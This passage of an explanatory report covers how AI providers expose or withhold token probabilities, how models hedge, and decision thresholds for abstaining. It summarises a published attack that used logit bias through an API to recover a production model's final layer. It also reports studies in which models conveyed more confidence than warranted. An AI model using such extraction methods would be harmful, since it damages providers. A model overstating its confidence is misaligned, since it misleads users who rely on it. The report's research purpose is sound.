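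### What developers can get

Developers use a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), sending a prompt and some settings to the provider's servers and getting text back. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one such API, describes a setting that also returns the log probability of each token in the answer. Another setting adds up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. For the question about the capital of France, a developer could see that "Lyon" had a probability of 0.40 and "Paris" 0.35. The page warns that support for settings varies between models, especially for newer reasoning models.

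OpenAI's best models are among those exceptions. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log probabilities nor custom values for temperature and top-p. More generally, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that developers must remove these settings unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none." Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that option. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they return log probabilities only when they answer without reasoning, so developers who use them must choose between the two.

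Developers have sometimes had to experiment to find out which models and settings return log probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another found that GPT-5.1 did return log probabilities, but that a request that set only the number of alternative tokens succeeded without returning log probabilities.

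Anthropic doesn't offer log probabilities. *Class: MessageCreateParams*, a 2026 reference page for the company's Ruby library, lists the settings a request can contain, and none of them returns probabilities. Anthropic has also been removing control over sampling. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* that the model no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three and warns that some values cause an error.

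In 2025, Google's cloud service offered log probabilities for some Gemini models, but not through every API. In the Google forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin asked why a request to Gemini 2.0 Flash had failed. A reply explained that the version of the API that accepts OpenAI-style requests did not yet support log probabilities.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read the logit of every token in the vocabulary and the activations used by probes.

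| Model | Token probabilities | Custom temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning off | Apparently, with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No |
| Open-weight model on one's own computers | For the whole vocabulary | Yes |

A developer without access to token probabilities can still ask the model how confident it is or compare its repeated answers. Repeated answers are harder to interpret when the developer can't change the temperature. Meyer and colleagues measured agreement among repeated answers, using a temperature of 0.8 for DeepSeek Flash's extra answers, but they had to use the provider's default for Claude Sonnet 5. The two models' agreement scores may therefore differ partly because of the temperature settings.

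Anthropic may restrict temperature to protect its watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in text so that software can later identify the source. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that text from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature. This motive is only a guess, because Anthropic began restricting sampling settings months before that note appeared.

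### Why providers withhold the numbers

The best-documented risk for providers is that probabilities reveal information about the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used an API to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models. A model computes its logits by multiplying a vector for the context with a fixed vector for each token. If the context vector has only two entries, as in the customer-support example, and we ignore the constants, an outsider can usually construct the logits for any prompt by adding multiples of the logits from two others. The same reasoning applies to real models, whose context vectors have far more entries. With enough complete sets of logits, an outsider can work out how many entries the vectors have and recover the token vectors, up to a change of coordinates.

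The API listed only a few of the most likely tokens, but it let developers add a constant to the logit of any token. The researchers used this to push other tokens into the list a few at a time, then subtracted the constant. For less than $20, they found that the context vectors of the models ada and babbage had 1,024 and 2,048 entries. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The attack recovers only one layer, so it doesn't produce a working copy of the model. But probabilities can also help someone train an imitation, because they carry more information than the chosen token alone.

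Some providers also want to keep their models' reasoning hidden. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it cited competitive advantage among its reasons for not showing users the raw reasoning. Anthropic includes "reasoning extraction" among the categories it lists for declined requests to Fable 5.2. Returning every reasoning token with its log probability would reveal the reasoning, but a provider could still return probabilities for the visible answer alone.

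Those probabilities would be easy to misread, because the probability of the final answer can be close to 1 after one chain of reasoning even if another run would reach a different answer. This is a plausible reason for a provider to withhold them, but OpenAI's error message gives no reason for the rule.

Neither the risk of copying nor a model's use of reasoning explains every case of missing log probabilities. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, so anyone could already copy it, but DeepSeek's API still rejected requests for R1's log probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user points out that gpt-5-chat did not reason and still returned no log probabilities. The user speculates that OpenAI dropped the feature because it had been maintaining a separate calculation to keep the published probabilities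 from revealing too much. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Meyer and colleagues warn that users may trust a precise number too much even when it is well calibrated on average. This is a reason not to display confidence carelessly, but it doesn't justify withholding log probabilities from developers, who could test and recalibrate them before showing users anything.

### What it means for wording to be faithful

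The chat windows of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally don't show a probability with an answer, so any sign of uncertainty has to be in the text. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think." Wording is faithful if its hedges match the model's uncertainty.

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva turn this into a score. For each claim in an answer, they compare the model's confidence, measured by whether repeated answers agree with the claim, with its decisiveness, the probability that a reader would infer from the wording. For an answer with $n$ claims,

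$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\text{decisiveness}_i - \text{confidence}_i\,\right|.$$

Suppose a model's answer contains two claims, and its confidence is 0.95 in the first and 0.45 in the second. If it states both flatly, each has a decisiveness of 1, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.55, and faithfulness is 0.70. Adding "possibly" to the second claim might lower that claim's decisiveness to 0.5, which raises faithfulness to 0.95. If the model instead opens with "I'm not sure, but" and readers apply that to both claims, both have a decisiveness of 0.5. Faithfulness is then 0.75, barely better than with no hedge, because the reliable claim now sounds doubtful too.

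Wording that faithfully reflects a model's confidence can still mislead. If a model asked for the capital of France names Lyon in 95% of its samples and writes "The capital is almost certainly Lyon," the wording matches its confidence, but the answer is wrong. Readers want to know how likely the answer is to be right, so faithful wording helps them only to the extent that the model's confidence is calibrated.

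A model's confidence in an answer depends on how it is measured. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) gave open models competing versions of a factual statement, such as that a person died in Afghanistan or that the same person died in Iran, and converted the probabilities of the full sentences into a confidence for each answer. They repeated this with five phrasings of every statement. If four phrasings favor the same answer with a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth favors another, the averaged confidence is 4 × 0.9/5, or 0.72.

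Averaging over five phrasings instead of using one cut the calibration error from 0.267 to 0.053 for Google's Gemma-3-4B and from 0.114 to 0.034 for Qwen3.5-9B. (These figures use bins that each hold the same number of answers.) Most of the models were overconfident with only one phrasing, so hedges chosen to match the probability of a single sentence would have been too weak.

### How well models hedge

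Yona and colleagues give equal weight to every level of confidence when they average their scores. A model that never hedges would then score about 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and its average confidence is 0.5. Yona and colleagues tested several commercial chat models from OpenAI and Google and concluded that the models conveyed their uncertainty poorly.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compares wording with accuracy instead. Language models seldom expressed uncertainty when answering questions, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to express their confidence, an average of 47% of the confidently worded answers were wrong. The paper also found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in the human preferences that developers use in post-training. Training on such preferences could teach a model to stop hedging.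 The reward models in the previous section showed a similar bias, favoring high stated confidence.

These results come from models that are now at least two years old, and the 47% figure also depends on how difficult the questions were. The lack of hedging is harder to attribute to difficult questions, since it occurred in wrong answers.

A model that can't tell one hedge from another is unlikely to choose the right one. Kissling and colleagues tested whether models can tell them apart by inserting "possibly" or "certainly" into factual statements, or by opening the statements with a phrase such as "I'm 25% confident that." The smaller models were largely insensitive to expressions of doubt, while the confidence of larger ones began to change with the wording. The largest models in the study had about 12 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well today's commercial models do.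 The study also tested how models respond to hedges written by someone else, which may differ from how they choose their own.

Long answers are a harder test because each claim may need a different hedge. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state a confidence for every claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked the claims against Wikipedia without seeing the confidences. It marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers reviewed these and overturned 15 of the verdicts. The final count was 83 claims that Wikipedia supported, 5 that it contradicted, and 12 that it didn't settle.

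The supported claims had an average confidence of 92%, compared with 83% for the contradicted ones. With only five false claims, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the model's confidence carried some information. An app could easily lose most of that information by replacing the numbers with words, since many people would describe both 83% and 92% as "very likely."

### What readers understand by "likely"

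Even a well-chosen hedge works only if the reader understands it as the writer meant it. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent of the US Central Intelligence Agency describes a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility." He asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Some organizations have responded by publishing definitions, but these differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, while US intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%. An outcome with a probability of 60% is therefore "likely" in an intelligence report but not in a climate report. A chatbot's user normally has no such definition to consult, and the model learned the word from writers who used it in many different ways.

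Writing "about 60%" avoids this ambiguity, but it makes the estimate look more exact than it may be. As earlier sections showed, a stated figure can shift by several percentage points when the prompt changes, and in small models it can be far too high. A developer could show both the word and the number, as in "likely (about 60%)," but would still need to check the number against graded answers.

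### Making the wording carry confidence

Prompting is the easiest way to improve hedges. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that standard prompts brought only marginal gains across a wide range of models and tasks. Its own prompts, inspired by how people reflect on their thinking, improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new answers to the originals in 83% of comparisons. The paper also found that some methods for calibrating confidence to factual accuracy made wording less faithful. This can happen because faithful wording reflects how consistently a model gives an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, stating it without a hedge is faithful but poorly calibrated to accuracy.

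Training can instead target what the reader concludes. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues first taught Llama 2 7B to include phrases such as "I am certain that" or "I estimate a 30% chance of" in its passages. They then used reinforcement learning, with a simulated reader that read each passage and gave probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The model earned a higher reward when those probabilities were closer to the truth.

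This applies the same principle as the rewards for stated confidence in the previous section, but to the reader's probability, so the model can use any wording that works.

In both automated and human evaluations, the resulting model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, with similar accuracy. The method depends on how closely the simulated reader resembles real readers. If the simulated reader takes "likely" to mean 80% and a real user takes it to mean 60%, the model will learn wording that misleads the user.

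### What companies ask of their models

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, advise models to communicate uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. They rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

When a model should hedge depends on how much better or worse each outcome is, not only on how the outcomes rank. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4 points. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, a confident answer earns $2p - 4(1-p)$ on average and a hedged one earns $p - (1-p)$, so the confident wording is better when $p$ is above 0.75. If a confident wrong answer loses 9 points instead of 4, the ranking is the same, but $p$ must exceed 0.89. Someone has to decide how bad a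 confident error is, and the answer is presumably different for a film recommendation and a drug dose.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge its uncertainty and to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, which is close to the definition of faithful wording above. Anthropic also asks for uncertainty that fits the evidence, so Claude is supposed to be calibrated as well as faithful. These are Anthropic's aims, and only tests can show how far a model meets them.

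App developers can then change the wording with their own instructions. OpenAI offers them sample prompts for GPT-6 Astra. One tells the model not to add "unsolicited warnings, disclaimers" or approval steps because of hypothetical risks. Another, intended to reduce stock phrases, tells it to avoid "vague qualifiers." These are reasonable ways to cut boilerplate, but a model that follows them too broadly may also remove "this may be wrong" from an answer where the user needs that warning. Users don't normally see these instructions, so they can't tell whether an answer has no hedges because the model was confident or because the developer asked for a cleaner style.

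### General warnings

Chat products also display a standing notice. ChatGPT, for example, has displayed one saying that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice is true, but because it is the same for every answer, it has no discrimination, like the confidence of 0.65 on every answer in the first section. It also omits how often the product is wrong, which kinds of question it handles badly and which sentence in an answer is least reliable.

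Suppose 5 of 100 answers are wrong. A user who heeds the notice and checks answers at random will find, on average, one error for every 20 checks, and may soon stop checking. If the app instead marked the 20 answers with the lowest confidence, and those contained 4 of the 5 errors, a user who checked the marked answers would find one error for every 5 checks. The remaining error would be among the 80 unmarked answers, which the user might now be less likely to check.

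Chat products can flag particular statements without showing token probabilities. In September 2023, Google added a button to its chatbot Bard (later renamed Gemini) that compared statements in an answer with web pages and highlighted those for which it found supporting or conflicting material. The highlighting depends on what other people have published rather than on the model's confidence, so it can catch an error that the model repeats in every sample. It is less useful for questions about the user's own situation, which no web page describes.

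## What turns a probability into a decision, and whether models do it themselves

To turn a probability such as the mushroom app's 0.95 into a decision, someone has to put values on being right and being wrong. A short calculation then gives the confidence needed to act.

### The cost threshold

Suppose that acting on an answer brings a benefit $B$ if the answer is right and a cost $C$ if it is wrong, while doing nothing brings neither. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of acting is

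$$pB - (1-p)C.$$

This is positive when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

The right-hand side is the threshold. Doubling both $B$ and $C$ leaves it unchanged, so only their ratio matters.

If a user wants to cook the mushroom, a good meal might be worth 1 and poisoning −1,000. The threshold for cooking it is then 1,000/1,001, or just over 0.999. At the app's probability of 0.95, the expected value of cooking it is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.05, so the user should leave it alone. Another user, given the same name and probability, only wants to note the name in a nature diary, where a correct entry is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. The threshold is then 0.5 and the expected value is 0.90, so this user should write "chanterelle."

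The figure of 1,000 is a guess, but the cook doesn't need an exact one. If the probability that the mushroom is edible is 0.95, cooking it is worthwhile only if poisoning is less than 19 times as bad as the meal is good, because 0.95/0.05 = 19. Anyone who thinks poisoning is worse than that should decide not to cook it.

Doing nothing can have consequences too, so $B$ and $C$ should measure the difference between acting and not acting. In an example, *Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024) assigns a loss of 1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and a loss of 3 to being caught in the rain without one. Compared with leaving it at home, taking the umbrella gains 3 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the threshold is 1/(3+1), or 0.25. At a 30% chance of rain, this person should take the umbrella even though it probably won't rain. A forecast that gave only the most likely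 outcome, "no rain," would omit the 30% chance this person needs to decide. Similarly, the cook's decision depends on the 5% chance of a jack-o'-lantern, which the app's printed answer doesn't mention.

### Paying for a second opinion

The alternative to accepting a model's answer is often to have a person check it. Suppose a check costs \$2 and always finds the right answer, while accepting a wrong answer costs \$10. Accepting a right answer saves \$2, and accepting a wrong one costs \$8 more than a check would have. The threshold is therefore 8/(2+8), or 0.8, the figure used in the first section. If a check costs $d$ and an error costs $E$, software should accept an answer when

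$$p > 1 - \frac{d}{E}.$$

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* in 1970. Chow was writing about pattern recognition, but the reasoning is the same for a chatbot.

Kalai and colleagues use the same threshold to score tests of language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. Here $B = 1$ and $C = L$, so the threshold is

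$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.75$, a model with a 75% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.75 whether it answers or abstains.

### What calibration guarantees

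As the first section explained, a person who has only a perfectly calibrated prediction can do no better than to treat it as the true probability. Höltgen derives a related result about the payoffs people actually receive over a series of decisions, rather than their expected payoffs.

Take 20 days, ten with a 20% forecast of rain and ten with a 40% forecast. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, it rains on two of the first ten days and four of the others. With the umbrella costs above, the totals are:

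| Policy | Total over 20 days |
|---|---|
| Take the umbrella when the forecast is above 25% | −12 |
| Always take it | −14 |
| Never take it | −18 |

Höltgen proves that this holds generally. If the forecasts are calibrated at every level and the payoffs are the same each day, no other threshold gives a better total payoff than the cost threshold. The proof doesn't assume that the weather is random. It works because calibrated forecasts add up to the number of rainy days, so the predicted total payoff equals the actual one.

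A forecast can be calibrated and still lead to a worse total. Rain falls on 6 of the 20 days, so a forecast of 30% every day would also be calibrated, but the person would then take the umbrella every day, for a total of −14 instead of −12.

The guarantee also applies to a series of decisions, so it doesn't identify the best choice for one person on one occasion. The bad days can average out over years of carrying an umbrella, but eating a poisonous mushroom may be fatal the first time. A person may also care more about the worst outcome than about the total. As Höltgen notes, avoiding the worst outcome would mean taking the umbrella whenever the forecast probability of rain is above zero.

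If the payoffs vary, the forecasts need to be calibrated separately for each group of cases with the same payoffs. For example, rain may do more harm on windy days, and a forecast that is calibrated over all days may be too low on windy ones.

A decision threshold reflects only the costs that someone has counted. A company setting a threshold for denying refunds, for example, may count the money it saves but not the time customers spend appealing. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can't correct for a missing cost. Assigning the same cost to every error can also mislead, because some wrong answers are much worse than others. Overstating an elevator's capacity, for instance, is more dangerous than understating it.

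Finally, the action may change the outcome. Höltgen assumes that the person can't influence the rain, but in many business and medical decisions, people can influence the outcome. Suppose a model predicts that one customer has a 60% chance of canceling a subscription and another has a 30% chance. A discount would lower the first customer's chance to 58% and the second's to 10%. A company that offers discounts to everyone above 50% would give one only to the first customer, although a discount would lower the second customer's chance by ten times as much. To decide who should get a discount, the company needs each customer's probability of canceling with and without it.

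### What miscalibration costs

The expected value of acting can also be written as

$$(B+C)(p-t),$$

where $t$ is the threshold. Miscalibration does harm when the confidence is on one side of $t$ and the true probability is on the other. The expected loss per decision is then $(B+C)\,|p-t|$.

Of the 200 answers in the first section, 100 had a confidence of 0.9 but an accuracy of 0.75. If a check costs \$2 and an error costs \$10, the threshold for accepting an answer unchecked is 0.8, so the software accepts all 100, and the 25 errors cost \$250. Checking all 100 answers would have cost \$200, so overconfidence adds \$50. The formula gives the same result, 100 × \$10 × 0.05 = \$50.

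If errors cost only \$6, the threshold falls to 0.67. The answers with a confidence of 0.9 had an accuracy of 0.75, and both numbers are above the threshold, so the software was right to accept them. The other 100 answers had a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.55, both below the threshold, so it was right to have them checked. The ECE is still 0.10, but the miscalibration costs nothing because it doesn't change either decision.

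A small calibration error can cause a large loss when the threshold is extreme. If the app shows a confidence of 0.9995 for a mushroom whose true probability of being a chanterelle is 0.99, the cook will eat it, even though the expected value of eating it is −9.01. The calibration error is less than one percentage point, which would be an excellent result in a published table.

This explains what a general-purpose score can and can't tell a particular user. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of scores for individual thresholds. For the Brier score, every threshold from 0 to 1 has equal weight. If we set $B + C$ to 1 and average the loss from miscalibration over all thresholds, we get

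$$\int_0^1 \text{loss}(t)\,dt = \frac{(c-p)^2}{2},$$

where $c$ is the confidence. This is half the squared gap that the Brier score charges for miscalibration. The Brier score is therefore a reasonable summary for a developer whose users have many different thresholds, but the cook cares almost entirely about what happens near 0.999.

### Can a model apply the threshold itself?

A user might be able to leave this arithmetic to a language model by writing that poisoning is 1,000 times as bad as the meal is good and asking whether to cook the mushroom. The decoder's rules ignore how good or bad each outcome would be, as the second section showed, but including this information in the prompt can change the token probabilities. Researchers can test whether the answer changes in the right way.

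According to Moon, a model can follow a stated threshold only if it can abstain, has a usable estimate of its probability of being correct, and compares that estimate with the threshold. A failure in any of these can lead to a poor score.

#### Leading models with a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. They gave each model every question in SimpleQA, either alone or with a statement of how much credit an abstention would earn. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows the average score per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

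| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Not stated, with check | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule improved every model's score. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the consistency check helped more, even though it gave the models no information about the penalty. For the other two, the two methods did about equally well. The models used their default settings, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the companies.

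The models abstained more as the threshold rose, as they should, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that when a model didn't abstain, less than 90% of its answers were right.

Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The scores alone don't show whether the models correctly applied the threshold to probabilities that were too high or misapplied it to reasonable ones.

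#### Small models and the words "I abstain"

Moon's experiments separate these possibilities, but mostly in small open models. The main set has 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), one from each of three post-training stages for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below the threshold. Some prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

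The table shows how often the 12 checkpoints abstained, on average, on 500 questions.

| Prompt | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. With the line, the models abstained about as often under a lenient threshold as under a strict one, so the 91% alone doesn't show that they were following the threshold.

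A model already abstaining on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, given Moon's other results. Without the line, there was plenty of room, and abstention still didn't rise. In four other open models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

Some decisions were also inconsistent with any fixed probability. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 because its confidence is too low, it should also decline at 0.9. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints violated this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one checkpoint did so on 40%. Moon cautions that stating the threshold might change a model's confidence, so a reversal may not be a mistake in applying the rule.

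The wording of the prompt affected abstention more than the threshold it stated. At the same threshold of 0.75, the model abstained 35% of the time with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. Asking for a short reply lowered the rate to 9%. When the prompt gave no threshold but allowed the model to say "I don't know," the rate was 55%.

Moon then removed the need to estimate a probability. Moon gave each model its own answer, the probability that it was correct and the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. They did better, averaging 0.182, when the prompt left out the question and answer. At least some of these models therefore have a problem beyond poorly estimating their own accuracy, since they barely used the threshold even when given the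 probability. Two of the models gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability, so the test doesn't completely isolate the problem for them.

A model that succeeds with a supplied number may still fail in practice. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model from Alibaba, scored 0.46 on this test, but with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention on real questions by only 3.4 points.

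Moon tested only models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so these results shouldn't be taken to describe leading models. On a newer version of SimpleQA, four of the small models scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, as Kalai and colleagues' models did on the original. None of the four abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the leading models responded to a higher threshold.

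#### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

A model might abstain because its confidence is low or because a question resembles others for which "I don't know" was a common reply. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to distinguish these two causes. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option questions with no way to abstain, and calculated its confidence in each answer from the token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time.

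The model's earlier confidence was the best predictor of which questions it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold. The confidence stated in words also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

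To get causal evidence, the researchers steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized open model from Google, much as Miao and Ungar did with stated confidence. They built the steering vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions and applied it while the model answered new ones. The abstention rate was 28.2% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

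This shows that a signal inside the model related to confidence controls whether it abstains. It is weaker evidence that the signal is an estimate of how likely the model is to be correct. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by comparing the probability of the model's best answer with the probability of the abstention option, so the steering vector may contain a general tendency to abstain. A further analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it has the same problem because its measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining.

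The signal was also not very informative. A probe trained on the model's activations just before it answered separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59. A model can base its decisions on confidence and still make poor ones if that confidence is a weak predictor of accuracy.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o confidence thresholds from 0% to 100%, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Moon notes that at a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions. It should have answered all of them, because even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

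GPT-4o was too cautious while the newer models in Kalai and colleagues' tests were too bold, possibly because the prompts differed. GPT-4o's prompt described abstaining as asking an "oracle" model for advice, which is a more attractive option than giving no answer. However, Gemma 3 27B hardly abstained with that same prompt until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's later results show its behavior with a prompt selected to make it abstain.

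#### Thresholds, error costs and bets

If a model understands the costs, it should make the same choice however someone describes them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with nine models and three kinds of decision. The models had to decide whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether to vote against a player in the party game Werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment to favor. Smolin and Wilder described the same payoffs in three ways:

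- **Threshold:** Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
- **Error costs:** Missing a case of the disease is nine times as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- **Bet:** Accepting the bet gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

All three give the same threshold, 1/(9+1). Smolin and Wilder used four thresholds, from 5% to 33.3%.

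The researchers asked for 16 responses to each case, including probabilities, ratings and yes-or-no decisions, because a model might not act on the probability it states. They then estimated the single number that best explained all the responses, which they call the model's belief. The implied threshold is the belief at which the model takes the action half the time. If a model follows its instructions, the implied threshold equals the stated one.

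Smolin and Wilder plot implied thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model and the strongest of the three, came closest to the stated thresholds, and its implied thresholds depended little on how the action was described. Qwen3 32B was further off, and Gemma 3 4B, the smallest, was further still. The weaker models often required a higher belief before accepting a bet than before taking the same action described another way. Smolin and Wilder note that this might reflect risk aversion rather than a mistake.

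In the most capable models, a single stated probability also contained over 90% of the information that the other responses gave about the model's choices. Asking these models for a probability is therefore a good way to find out what they will do, though the probability may still be inaccurate.

Smolin and Wilder compare a model's choices with its own beliefs, while Kalai and colleagues compare its answers with the truth. This difference may reconcile the good result for GPT-5.6 Terra with the negative scores of the leading models in Kalai and colleagues' tests. Suppose a model believes that its answers have an 85% chance of being right, but only 60% are. At a threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model follows the rule by answering, but its average score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points per question.

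No study has tested this explanation on the same models and questions. Smolin and Wilder used only low thresholds, for events in the world, while the negative scores came at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, for the models' own answers. The strongest models may apply low thresholds well and high ones badly.

Even a model that follows the rule may decide differently from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several chains of reasoning about each case and state a probability several times after each chain. Differences between chains accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case. If the probability is close to the threshold, the decision can therefore depend on which chain the model samples.

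All these tests also give the model information that chatbots usually lack. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold. "Is this a chanterelle?" could come from the cook or from the person with the diary, and even a model that did the arithmetic correctly would have to guess who was asking.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Separating the steps seems to help. Moon cites work by Wu and colleagues in which leading models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected value as separate tasks. Ordinary software can also do the last step by accepting only answers whose confidence is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers accepted.

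Moon tried this with the 12 small checkpoints, using the P(True) method from the third section and correcting the scores with isotonic regression. The software accepted 46% of the answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered 7% to 9% of the questions at every threshold.

At 0.5, the outside threshold clearly scored better, by 0.067 points per question on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain probably came from accepting more answers rather than choosing better ones, since Moon found no clear difference in accuracy when both methods accepted the same number. At 0.75, the difference was too small to tell which method was better, and at 0.9 it was slight.

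A model can also be trained to follow thresholds. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, one of the four small models, on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it on others. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds instead of two fixed this reversal, but the model's decisions still depended on the prompt's wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions answered at 0.75 to 93%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, though in a single run. Moon also cites a study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models each trained for one penalty did better than a threshold applied by software when penalties were high.

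How well an outside threshold works depends on how well the probabilities are calibrated. Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions on obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the software accepted 29% of the answers and did worse than if it had accepted none. With the correction fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the software was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5. The number of graded answers used to fit the correction also mattered. For OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 0.75, a correction based on 100 graded answers did worse than never answering, while one based on 200 did slightly better.

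## Models that return probabilities for software to act on

Software that compares a model's confidence with a threshold needs a probability, which chatbots are not designed to return. Since September 2026, companies have sold typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the caller supplies and write no text. The startup TypeSafe opened early access to the first, Jev, on September 15. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a community index was tracking more than 170 such models by late October.

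### What goes in and what comes back

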